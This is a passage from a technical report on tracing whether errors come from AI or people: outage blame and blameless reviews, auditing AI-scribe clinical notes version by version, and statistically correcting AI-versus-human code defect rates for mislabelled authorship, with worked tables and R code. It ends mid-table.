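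Only the NSA's outage has a documented connection to AI, and it is indirect. AI tools had helped find security flaws in the programming language PHP, which led to urgent patching. The director of national intelligence said some systems, including at the NSA, did not come back up after the patches. Without the AI-assisted discovery, that patching might not have happened in November. But the discovery was correct, and nothing in the director's account suggests that AI wrote the faulty part, so a record of errors by origin should not count this as an AI error. The other outages should stay under "unknown" until the organisations publish evidence of who or what introduced the faults.

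### Hindsight and the incentive to blame

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. One of the Financial Times' sources called the AWS outages "entirely foreseeable". The source may be right, but an outage is easier to call foreseeable after it has happened.

Canale and Soulis's experiments give some idea of how much knowing the outcome helps. Four of their models diagnosed finished failures and also watched the same 62 runs step by step without knowing which would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it knew the run had failed and could see all of it, but by only 30.6 points when it watched live. The other three models showed no clear difference. Models watching live could also act only before certain steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight.

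To fairly judge the developer who merged the rounding bug, the shop could show other developers the pull request as it looked that day, mixed with changes that turned out fine. If most of them also approve it, the shop should change the review process, because replacing the developer would make little difference.

Incentives can also distort an investigation. Amazon sells Kiro and benefits if the public accepts that a user caused the outage. An engineer who fears for their job benefits if investigators blame the AI tool. In the Concord case, the defendant makes Claude, and its opponents had a strong incentive to emphasise Claude's part. An incident report should therefore state who conducted the investigation and what they stood to gain, and include enough evidence for someone else to check the result.

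Many engineering teams use blameless reviews to reduce these pressures. Participants assume that everyone acted reasonably given what they knew, and the organisation agrees not to use their accounts to discipline anyone. This matters in AI-assisted work because the logs omit some facts that only people can supply. For example, only the developer knows whether they read the rounding code before merging it, and they are more likely to admit that they skimmed it if they won't lose their job for saying so.

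A blameless review still records who did what. An investigator can report that the developer approved the change in 40 seconds, then ask why that seemed long enough. Perhaps the AI reviewer had already approved the change, or 30 other changes were waiting. The same approach is useful for AI systems, since "the model hallucinated" can end an investigation as early as "human error" does. In the Concord case, an investigator would still need to know whether Claude could open the link.

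Some failures also require a decision about discipline or legal liability, which can't be made in a blameless review. The organisation should make that decision in a separate process with its own evidence, so that people can speak freely in the review.

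## Finding the source of errors in clinical notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a clinical consultation and drafts a note, which a clinician then edits and signs. The note passes through a fixed series of versions, so an investigator can often find the step that introduced an error if the clinic has kept them.

### From the consultation to the signed note

| Step | Who or what acts | Errors that can enter |
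|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Patient, clinician, relatives, interpreter | Someone misremembers, misspeaks or mistranslates |
| Recording | Microphone | Anything visible but unspoken is missing |
| Transcript | Speech recognition | Misheard words, words given to the wrong speaker |
| Draft | Language model | Facts left out, invented or distorted |
| Edit | Clinician | New mistakes, correct text deleted |
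| Signature | Clinician | None, but any remaining errors enter the medical record |
| Later reuse | Another clinician or scribe | Old errors copied into new notes |

The recording step is an easily overlooked source of errors. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) used smart glasses to film 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines, then gave an AI scribe either the video with its sound or the sound alone. Out of 2,160 details, the scribe left out 10 with video and 358 with sound alone. It got the strength and form of the medicine right 97% of the time with video but only 28% without, mostly because people could see the label and didn't read it aloud. The researchers had tuned the scribe's instructions on video, which put the audio version at some disadvantage. But a language model can't reliably write down a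 label that is missing from its input, so most of these omissions came from the decision to record only sound.

Speech recognition makes mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, report that the scribe at their Amsterdam hospital turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Scribes can also confuse speakers when several people are in the room. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six scribes in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. Two of the scribes often failed to tell more than two speakers apart and attributed a third person's statements to the patient in their notes.

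The model can also mishandle a correct transcript when drafting the note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a draft may keep an earlier statement after someone has corrected it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that two commercial scribes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

Some scribes also read the patient's chart. At the Amsterdam hospital, this lets the scribe match a spoken "diuretic" to the patient's prescription for 20 mg of furosemide. But an outdated medication list or an error from the last signed note could enter the draft the same way. An error in the draft may therefore have first appeared in a note from an earlier visit.

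### Mishearing and misdrafting

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) checked transcripts and notes separately. They played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five AI scribes. The four that produced transcripts made an average of 13.9 potentially important transcription errors per consultation, but only 19.5% of these, about three per consultation, affected the note.

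Notes from all five scribes averaged 16.4 errors each, about three quarters of them omissions. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the researchers checked the notes against a list of key facts and because the fifth scribe, which did worst, raised the average. Even so, most of the errors seem to have arisen during drafting. Medication errors may be an exception, since many appeared to come from misheard names.

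The researchers could not trace the most dangerous error in the study to its source. In a simulated case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor planned immediate admission and a specific antibiotic. The fifth scribe's note instead recorded that the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only after confirming an infection. That scribe produced an edited summary rather than a transcript, so the researchers could not check whether it had misrecognized the doctor's speech.

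A good transcript doesn't guarantee a good note. Ha and colleagues rated one scribe's transcripts excellent but its notes only good, and rated two other scribes' transcripts good and their notes excellent.

### What a signature shows

Meijer and de Jong write that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". Patients and colleagues can learn from the signature who must answer for the note, but not who or what produced a given sentence, or even whether the clinician read it.

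Even before AI scribes, doctors sometimes signed notes with marked gaps still in them. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes dictated by doctors. Software converted the speech to text, professional transcriptionists corrected it, and the doctors reviewed and signed the result. When the transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a conspicuous mark for the doctor to replace. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained such marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically important.

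Recording every error in an AI-drafted note under the person who signed it would make all the errors look human, as with merged code. Attributing them all to the AI scribe would be just as misleading, because people's errors also pass through the software into the note.

### How scribes passed on an interpreter's errors

In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interpreter's errors carry over into notes drafted by AI scribes. They wrote scripts for five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver, and planted 20 errors in the interpreter's lines. Three medical students acted out the scripts, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes in August 2025. Two reviewers then checked which of the interpreter's errors had reached the notes.

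| Planted errors | Number | In vendor A's notes | In vendor B's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
| Omissions | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Substitutions | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Additions | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| In interpreting the patient | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| In interpreting the clinician | 10 | 3 | 2 |

In one case, a caregiver said that a child's throat itched, the interpreter said that it was burning, and both notes recorded a burning throat. The interpreter introduced this error, and the scribes did not correct it, although the recording also contained the original Spanish.

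Language may partly explain the large difference between patient and clinician speech. The clinician spoke English, so a scribe that relies mainly on English could use the clinician's own words and ignore the interpreter's faulty Spanish. The patient's words were available in English only through the interpreter. Language can't be the whole explanation, because vendor A's notes included wheezing and a yellow crust on a rash, both of which the interpreter had left out. Rabotin and colleagues did not examine the transcripts, so they could not tell whether the other Spanish details were lost in speech recognition or in drafting.

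Some errors had more than one origin. In one case, a clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools. The interpreter left out half of the question, but the scribes apparently paired the patient's answer with the clinician's full question. Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as the interpreter's errors. Without them, the totals fall to 9 of 20 (45%) for vendor A and 11 of 20 (55%) for vendor B.

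A note can also hide an interpreter's error. In another script, the clinician told the patient to take two Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. Both notes gave six hours, so the study counted the error as not passed on. But the patient had heard "four", and anyone reading the note later would believe the patient had received the right instruction.

### How often drafts contain errors

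*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. A severity of 4 or 5 meant that the error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Severity 4 or 5 |
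|---|---|---|
| Omission: something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination: something nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion: something discussed but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias: wording or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error in the most severe group. In one, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

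These rates may not represent all 7,545 notes. The physicians were volunteers and early adopters of the scribe. Each was supposed to rate 20 drafts, 620 in all, but most rated fewer. If they skipped the reviews on busy days, the sample could lack the most complicated consultations. They also rated drafts from their own visits, usually from memory a few hours later, without checking a recording. So the ratings don't show whether the scribe misheard something or made a mistake in drafting, and some "omissions" may be things that nobody said aloud.

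In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors check notes sentence by sentence against transcripts of mostly mock consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information that the note left out.

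These two percentages have different denominators, but *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) quotes both as if they were shares of the nearly 13,000 note sentences. The 450 notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions each, so omissions were about nine times as common. But the reviewers judged that 44% of hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected, compared with 17% of omissions.

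The overall rates combine 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, including one in which clinicians wrote the notes, so the rates don't describe any one scribe. All the AI drafts came from an old version of GPT-4. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe. They started from finished transcripts, so their figures leave out speech recognition errors.

The experiments are more useful for showing where drafting errors come from. In one, the researchers had the model extract a list of facts from each transcript before writing the note. Serious hallucinations across 25 notes rose to 25, from 4 with an earlier version that wrote the note directly. In another series, better instructions cut serious omissions from 61 to none. An error that first appears in the model's text can therefore come partly from the people who design the scribe's workflow and write its instructions.

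*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 32% said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. When asked how serious the errors were, 14% chose answers from significant to critical. They most often linked errors to consultations with several people present (38%), complex medical histories (35%) and patients whose first language was not English (31%). These answers cover only errors the doctors noticed, so they can't show how many errors remained in signed notes.

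Notes written without AI contain errors too. In an earlier study, Zhou and colleagues found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes. Asgari and colleagues cite research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own test, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions. An AI scribe may also prevent some human errors. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), some physicians said it helped them avoid the slips they make when typing and listening at once.

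### Comparing the draft with the signed note

Comparing the AI draft with the signed note shows what the clinician changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians and found 713 edited passages. Forty percent of these involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% involved symptoms and 27% involved medication.

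Many edits corrected or added facts, such as changing "Keppra one pump" twice a day to "Keppra 500 mg". Others made a diagnosis less certain, introduced specialty terms or shortened the text. Guo and colleagues had no audio and did not verify the facts, so they could not tell which drafts were wrong or why a clinician had made a change. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they edited because of legal and billing scrutiny as well as errors.

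Counting edits is therefore a poor way to count a scribe's errors. The UC Davis physicians gave a perfect score to 68% of the drafts they rated, but in a separate set of 960 notes from the same pilot, they left only 143 (14.9%) unedited. Many edits probably improved drafts that had no errors. A note may also have gone unedited either because the draft was good or because the physician didn't read it.

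Zhou and colleagues had the audio and every later version of the dictated notes they studied. They carefully transcribed the recordings themselves and compared each version with their transcripts.

| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 7.8% |

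These totals show how much each round of checking helped, but an auditor has to trace each remaining error to find where it came from. One signed note had "grown mass" instead of "groin mass", a speech recognition error that two people had missed. A transcriptionist also introduced an error by typing "hom" for "him".

### An audit that compares adjacent versions

A clinic can trace errors in this way for a sample of its notes:

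1. Save the audio, transcript, draft, edits and signed note, along with any chart data the scribe read and the version of the software.
2. Establish the facts from the audio and, where the patient could be mistaken, from other sources such as pharmacy records.
3. List every clinically relevant error in any version, including errors that someone later corrected.
4. Assign each error to the first version that contains it. For an omission, this is the first version that lacks the information.
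5. Record whether anyone corrected the error, and at which step.

Suppose a patient says, "I take 50 milligrams of metoprolol, no, sorry, 25, once a day." The patient also says they quit smoking 15 years ago and have no allergies, but the pharmacy's records correctly show a penicillin allergy.

| Correct fact | Audio | Transcript | Draft | Signed note | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
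| 25 mg of metoprolol | 50 mg, corrected to 25 mg | 50 mg, corrected to 25 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | Drafting model |
| Once a day | Once | Once | Once | Twice | Clinician's edit |
| Stopped smoking 15 years ago | 15 years | 50 years | 50 years | 15 years | Speech recognition |
| Penicillin allergy | No allergies | No allergies | No allergies | No allergies | Patient |

The AI, the clinician and the patient each introduced one of the three errors in the signed note. The clinician also corrected a fourth error, which the speech recognition software had introduced. If the auditor had only the draft and the signed note, the clinician's correction and the clinician's mistake would look alike, since each changes one detail. Comparing the two documents would not reveal the wrong dose or the missing allergy.

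The first version with an error shows the step where the error appeared, but that step is not always the full cause. In the black stools case, the false denial would first appear in the draft, but it also depended on the interpreter's omission, so the auditor should record its origin as mixed. To learn why a model made a drafting error, the auditor can replay that step with different instructions, as Asgari and colleagues did on a larger scale in their experiments.

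For omissions, the auditor also has to check whether the information was in the recording. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* does this by labelling each fact in the clinician's note according to whether the transcript supports it. If the doctor saw a rash but never mentioned it, the drafting model did not cause the omission.

Reviewers will miss some errors. In a subset of Zhou and colleagues' notes that two people checked independently, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of these were minor wording changes. AI can help find errors, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges tend to overlook omissions. One of the prompts it reproduces has the judge examine everything worded differently in the note, which directs attention away from what is missing.

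The method of checking also affects the mix of errors that an audit finds. Fox and colleagues used AI to search 565 notes from three commercial scribes. The search proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 618 remained after a filter for importance and a challenge by two other AI models. Omissions made up 23.1% of these 618, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. Fox and colleagues conclude that differences in method alone could explain such a gap. A clinic that compares scribes, or one scribe over time, should therefore use the same method each time.

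### Keeping or deleting the audio

At the Amsterdam hospital, the system deletes the audio after one week. How much a later investigator can establish depends on which versions remain.

| What the clinic still has | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Audio, transcript, draft and signed note | The step at which most errors entered |
| Transcript, draft and signed note | Whether an error entered before drafting, during drafting or in the clinician's edit |
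| Draft and signed note | Whether the error was in the draft or the clinician added it |
| Signed note only | That the note is wrong, if other evidence shows it |

In the metoprolol example, if the audio were deleted, the speech recognition error would make it look as if the patient had said they stopped smoking 50 years ago. An auditor could no longer tell whether the patient misspoke or the software transcribed the words incorrectly.

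One week is long enough for a planned audit but too short for many errors that people find by chance. A wrong dose may go unnoticed until the patient needs a new prescription months later. Some clinicians may not even sign the note within a week. The doctors in Zhou and colleagues' study took an average of four and a half days to review and sign, and one note went unsigned for 146 days.

There are still good reasons to delete recordings. They contain patients' voices, relatives' remarks and private conversation that does not belong in a medical record, and a leak would expose all of it. Ontario's privacy rules, which the scribes in Ha and colleagues' study had to meet, limit the use of health information to authorised purposes and require proper disposal.

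Meijer and de Jong suggest asking whether the patient is "ok for the computer to listen in" so that the doctor doesn't have to type. A patient who agrees to that has not clearly agreed to let a reviewer play the recording later to audit the note. Only 63% of the scribe users in the UK survey said they routinely asked for consent at all.

A workable compromise is to ask a random sample of patients for permission to audit their consultations, review the recordings within a week, and then delete the audio but keep the findings. If someone reports a serious error before a recording is deleted, the clinic should keep that recording until it has investigated, where the law and the patient's consent allow. The sample should include enough consultations that involve interpreters, relatives or complex histories, because the UK doctors reported the most errors in these.

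## Correcting error rates for wrong authorship labels

Any method for deciding whether a person or an AI system wrote something mislabels some cases, which distorts the error rates calculated from its labels. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they compare disease rates in people with and without some exposure, such as working with pesticides, because people misremember their exposures and records are incomplete. Epidemiologists call this distortion misclassification bias, and their methods for dealing with it also work for code, with AI authorship in place of exposure and defects in place of disease.

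### Labels that are equally unreliable for all changes

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes to its code in a year. AI writes 4,000 of them, with a defect rate of 6%, and people write the other 6,000, with a defect rate of 3%. The true ratio of the AI defect rate to the human one is therefore 2.0. The company labels each change from traces such as commit trailers. The labels have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, so they miss 40% of the AI changes and wrongly attribute 2% of the human ones to AI.

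Of the 240 defective AI changes, 144 get the AI label. On average, 3.6 of the 180 defective human changes also get it, for a total of 147.6. The other counts are calculated the same way.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 240 | 180 | 147.6 | 272.4 |
| Sound | 3,760 | 5,820 | 2,372.4 | 7,207.6 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,520 | 7,480 |
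| Defect rate | 6% | 3% | 5.86% | 3.64% |

Wrong labels make the ratio of AI to human defect rates appear as 1.6 when it is really 2.0. *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* (Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen, 2021) describes each observed rate as a weighted average of the two true rates. Of the 7,480 changes labelled human, 1,600 (21%) are AI work, which raises the "human" defect rate from 3% to 3.64%. The AI rate barely changes, because only 120 of the 2,520 changes labelled AI are human work.

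Mislabelling AI work as human distorts the ratio more when AI writes a larger share of the code. If AI wrote 8,000 of the 10,000 changes, the same labels would give a ratio of only 1.2. When AI work is rare, the main risk is mislabelling human work as AI.

*Information bias*, a methods chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, calls this kind of labelling error non-differential because the sensitivity and specificity are the same for defective and sound items. With only two labels, such error moves the ratio towards 1 on average.

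### Why the true difference can still be smaller

When labelling errors shrink differences, the true difference is not necessarily larger than the one a study found, though researchers often assume it must be. *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) shows that the shrinkage is an average over many repetitions of a study, and any single study is also subject to chance.

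They simulated studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed, with a true risk ratio of 1.5 and a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. When the risk without exposure was 1%, the average observed ratio was 1.28, but 19% of the studies found a ratio above 1.5, and 9% found one below 1, which would make a harmful exposure look protective. When that risk was 10%, almost every result fell between 1 and 1.5, because chance mattered less. Defects in code can easily be rare enough for chance to matter. If the company in the example had only 1,000 changes, roughly a quarter of such studies would find a ratio above the true 2.0 (calculated here).

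The rule also has conditions that comparisons of AI and human work can easily break. One is that there are only two categories. Suppose a team adds a "mixed" label, and mixed changes have the same 3% defect rate as human ones. If the team correctly labels 1,000 mixed changes but also labels 300 of its 1,000 AI-only changes as mixed, the mixed group's defect rate appears to be 3.7%, which makes mixed authorship seem riskier than human authorship when it is not.

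Another condition is that the study compares individual changes. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that non-differential errors exaggerate a difference when researchers compare whole groups. Suppose AI writes 20% of one repository and 80% of another, with the same true defect rates as before. The repositories' overall defect rates are 3.6% and 5.4%. Wrong labels don't change these rates, but they lower the apparent AI shares to 13.6% and 48.4%, so the same rise in defects appears to come from a much smaller rise in AI use. Extending a straight line through the two points to 0% and 100% AI gives an AI-to-human defect ratio of 2.8 instead of 2.0.

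### When investigators look harder at defective changes

When a change turns out to be defective, people have a reason to investigate how it was made. They read the session files, question the developer and discover AI involvement that the trailers did not record. Suppose this raises the sensitivity to 90% among defective changes, while it stays at 60% among sound ones. The specificity is still 98% for both.

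| | AI-written | Human-written | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 240 | 180 | 219.6 | 200.4 |
| Sound | 3,760 | 5,820 | 2,372.4 | 7,207.6 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,592 | 7,408 |
| Defect rate | 6% | 3% | 8.47% | 2.71% |

The ratio is now 3.1. Correcting the labels of only the defective changes made the labels more accurate overall but the comparison worse. This is differential misclassification, in which the rate of labelling errors depends on whether the change is defective. It can make a ratio too high or too low. If developers were more likely to hide their use of AI after a defect, AI work would look safer than it is.

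IARC describes the same problem in interviews with cancer patients. Someone with cancer has often thought hard about possible causes and may remember minor contact with pesticides that a healthy person has forgotten. This difference in recall biases the comparison between the two groups even if the patients' memories are accurate.

The best prevention is to label authorship before anyone knows which changes are defective, for example with records made during the work. If labelling has to happen later, the team can mix defective and sound changes and hide the bug reports and later fixes from the person labelling the changes. Hiding this information is easier for code than in cancer studies, where IARC notes that interviewers can rarely work without knowing who is ill.

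### Correcting the counts

If a team knows the sensitivity and specificity of its labels, it can work backwards to the true counts. For a single share, such as the proportion of changes that AI wrote, it can use the same correction that Daniotti and colleagues applied to their classifier. Epidemiologists know it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

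true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, the labels attribute 25.2% of changes to AI, and the formula gives 0.232/0.58, or 40%, which is correct.

To correct defect rates, the team needs the true numbers of defective and sound changes by each kind of author. A matrix can describe how the labels mix the two groups:

```
| labelled AI    |   | sensitivity      1 - specificity |   | AI-written    |
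| labelled human | = | 1 - sensitivity  specificity     | × | human-written |
```

Inverting the matrix turns the labelled counts back into true ones. Writing *se* for sensitivity and *sp* for specificity, the result is

AI-written = (*sp* × labelled AI − (1 − *sp*) × labelled human) / (*se* + *sp* − 1)

The team applies this once to the defective changes and once to the sound ones, and subtracts each answer from its group's total to get the human-written count. In the first example:

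- Defective: (0.98 × 147.6 − 0.02 × 272.4) / 0.58 = 240 by AI, leaving 180 by people.
- Sound: (0.98 × 2,372.4 − 0.02 × 7,207.6) / 0.58 = 3,760 by AI, leaving 5,820 by people.

These are the true counts, so the rates are again 6% and 3%.

The same correction fails badly on the second example. With a sensitivity of 60% for all changes, it attributes 364 of the 420 defects to AI and only 56 to people. The corrected rates are 8.8% for AI and 0.95% for people, a ratio of 9.3. The uncorrected ratio of 3.1 was much closer to the truth.

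Measuring sensitivity on a random sample of all changes would not solve this. In the second example, the overall sensitivity is 61.8%, close to the 60% for sound changes, because most AI changes are sound. Correcting with that value gives the right number of AI changes, 4,000, but a defect ratio of 7.9 instead of the true 2.0. Recovering the true ratio requires separate sensitivities for defective changes (90%) and sound ones (60%).

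The difference between the groups can be small in real data. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* (Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey in which 11,180 people stated whether they were vegetarian and listed everything they had eaten on one or two days. Of the self-described vegetarians, 68% listed meat, poultry or fish. Measured against the food lists, the self-descriptions had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 98%.

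Ghoreishi and colleagues then estimated the link between diet and low bone density as an odds ratio, where 1 means no association.

| Method | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Self-description, uncorrected | 1.11 (0.76 to 1.63) |
| Corrected with the same accuracy for everyone | 2.16 (1.06 to 4.94) |
| Corrected separately for people with and without low bone density | 1.33 (0.45 to 3.54) |
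| Food lists | 1.27 (0.80 to 2.01) |

The first correction moved the result further from the one based on the food lists than no correction did. Yet the self-descriptions were almost equally accurate in the two groups. From the published counts, sensitivity was 33% for people with low bone density and 36% for the others, and specificity was 98.2% and 98.7%. Half a point of specificity matters when only about 2% of people have the exposure, because false labels then make up much of the group labeled as exposed, just as they would make up much of the work labeled as AI's in a team that rarely uses AI.

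Even a valid correction does not make it more certain that AI work is worse (Greenland and Gustafson, 2006, *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty*). In one of IARC's examples, correction raises the odds ratio for night shifts and breast cancer from 1.16 to 1.29, but the 95% interval widens from 0.98–1.38 to 0.96–1.73 and still includes 1.

### Checking a sample of labels

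To find the sensitivity and specificity, a team needs a validation sample, a set of changes whose authorship it establishes by a better method. Session transcripts are a good choice where they exist. Otherwise, the team can ask the developers soon after the work, before anyone knows whether it contains a defect. An existing "human" dataset is not proof of human authorship, since Ghaleb found signs of AI use in 5% of one.

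A simple random sample usually contains too few defects. In the second example, 500 random changes would include about 21 defective ones, only 12 of them by AI. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* describes the same problem with programs that search health records for patients with a disease. If 2% of patients have the disease, a random sample of 500 includes about ten of them. A program that finds nine of those ten could have a true sensitivity from about 60% to nearly 100%.

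It is better to sample randomly within the defective and sound changes separately, for instance 200 of the 420 defective changes and 400 of the sound ones. If the team picks equal numbers of changes labelled AI and labelled human, it must weight the results by the size of each label group. Without weights, a check of 100 sound changes with each label would give a sensitivity of 82% instead of the true 60%, because the sample would contain far too few of the changes labelled human, which include the overlooked AI work.

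Teams can sometimes estimate sensitivity from outside data. Baum and colleagues compared Finland's vaccination register, which listed 51% of people in their seventies as vaccinated against influenza, with a survey that put the figure at 64%. They assumed the register contained no false vaccinations, which gave it a sensitivity of 51/64, or 80%. The correction raised the estimated effectiveness of the vaccine from 20% to 24%. A company could compare its AI labels with an anonymous survey of developers in the same way. But this gives only one overall figure, so it can't show whether the labels are more accurate for defective changes.

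Sensitivity and specificity figures from another company or an older tool may not apply. Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable figures perhaps the largest barrier to using their formula.

### Reporting a range

A validation sample gives only estimates of the labels' accuracy, and probabilistic bias analysis includes that uncertainty in the result. The computer draws a plausible value for each sensitivity and specificity, corrects the counts, and adds random variation based on the study's size. It repeats this thousands of times. The median of the corrected ratios is the estimate, and the middle 95% form the range.

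Suppose the team's checks on the second example find the following:

| | AI-written, labelled AI | AI-written, labelled human | Human-written, labelled human | Human-written, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 defective changes | 103 | 11 | 84 | 2 |
| 400 sound changes | 94 | 63 | 238 | 5 |

The package episensr, for the statistics language R, can run the analysis directly from these counts:

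```r
library(episensr)
labels <- matrix(c(220, 200, 2372, 7208), nrow = 2, byrow = TRUE,
  dimnames = list(c("Defective", "Sound"), c("AI", "Human")))
probsens(labels, type = "exposure", reps = 100000,
  seca  = list("beta", c(103, 11)),   # sensitivity, defective
  seexp = list("beta", c(94, 63)),    # sensitivity, sound
  spca  = list("beta", c(84, 2)),     # specificity, defective
  spexp = list("beta", c(238, 5)))    # specificity, sound
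```

The corrected ratio is about 2.0, with a 95% range of roughly 1.4 to 2.8 (estimated here with a formula instead of a simulation). The sensitivity for sound changes is the least certain input, so the team would gain most by checking more sound changes.

According to the package's manual page, *misclass*, the function assumes non-differential errors if the user supplies only the first sensitivity and specificity. A team that leaves out the two lines for sound changes would therefore get the wrong kind of correction. The function also discards any draw that produces a negative count. A few negative counts may be due to chance, but many suggest that the assumed accuracy does not fit the data.

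The same warning can appear in a simple correction. If the labels attribute 25.2% of changes to AI and a team assumes a specificity of 70%, the formula gives a negative share, because at that specificity 30% of changes should be labeled as AI even if AI made none of them. A possible share is weaker evidence that the assumptions are right than a negative share is that they are wrong, since the failed correction in the second example produced no negative counts.

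The range can be very wide when the exposure is rare. IARC applies the method to an Iranian study of opium use and head and neck cancer, in which a separate study had checked people's answers with urine tests. The uncorrected odds ratio was 5.33, and the simulation gave a median of 8.66 with a 95% range of 4.13 to 38.9. If the specificity for people without cancer were 87%, the lowest value the urine tests supported, nearly all their reports of opium use would be false and the odds ratio would exceed 200. The study still supports a link between opium and cancer, but the size of that link is very uncertain.

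### Why a larger dataset does not help

More data reduces random error but not systematic error. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study. In the second example, the uncorrected ratio of 3.1 has a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 3.8. With a million changes instead of 10,000, the interval would be 3.07 to 3.19. The larger study would look much more convincing, but neither interval contains the true ratio of 2.0.

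A larger dataset adds little precision after correction too, unless the validation sample also grows. With a million changes and the same 600 checks, the corrected range would narrow only from about 1.4–2.8 to about 1.5–2.6.

An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how a small validation sample can make a corrected estimate imprecise. In a survey in East Africa, 225 of 244 pregnant participants took a rapid HIV test, and 5.3% of those tested were positive. The corrected estimate of HIV prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV. Testing more people known not to have HIV would have improved the precision much more than testing more survey participants.

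### Errors in the defect label

The defect label can also be wrong. Some defects remain undiscovered, and some "fixes" change code that had no defect. If a team finds 70% of defects regardless of who wrote the code, and records no false ones, the rates in the running example fall to 4.2% and 2.1%. The ratio is still 2.0, which matches the exception that CTSpedia's *Measurement Bias* makes for outcome labels with perfect specificity. But the difference between the rates shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.1.

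False defects do affect the ratio. If the team also records 1% of sound changes as defective, the measured rates become 5.14% for AI changes and 3.07% for human ones, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.7. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct the rate within each group. It gives (0.0514 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 6% for the AI changes and 3% for the human ones.

How hard people look for defects may also depend on who wrote the code. IARC gives the example of firefighters, who probably get more medical screening than other people and may therefore appear to have more prostate cancer. If reviewers distrust AI code and find 90% of its defects but only 70% of those in human code, a true AI-to-human defect ratio of 2.0 appears as 2.6. If they skim AI code and find only 50% of its defects, the ratio appears as 1.4.

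Errors in the authorship and defect labels can create a difference in defect rates where none exists if they share a cause. Suppose AI and human changes are both 5% defective, and 40% of each go through a squash merge that deletes the AI trailer and breaks the link to later bug reports. The team then labels the squashed AI changes as human and records no defects for any squashed change.

| | Changes | Recorded defects | Rate |
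|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI | 2,400 | 120 | 5.0% |
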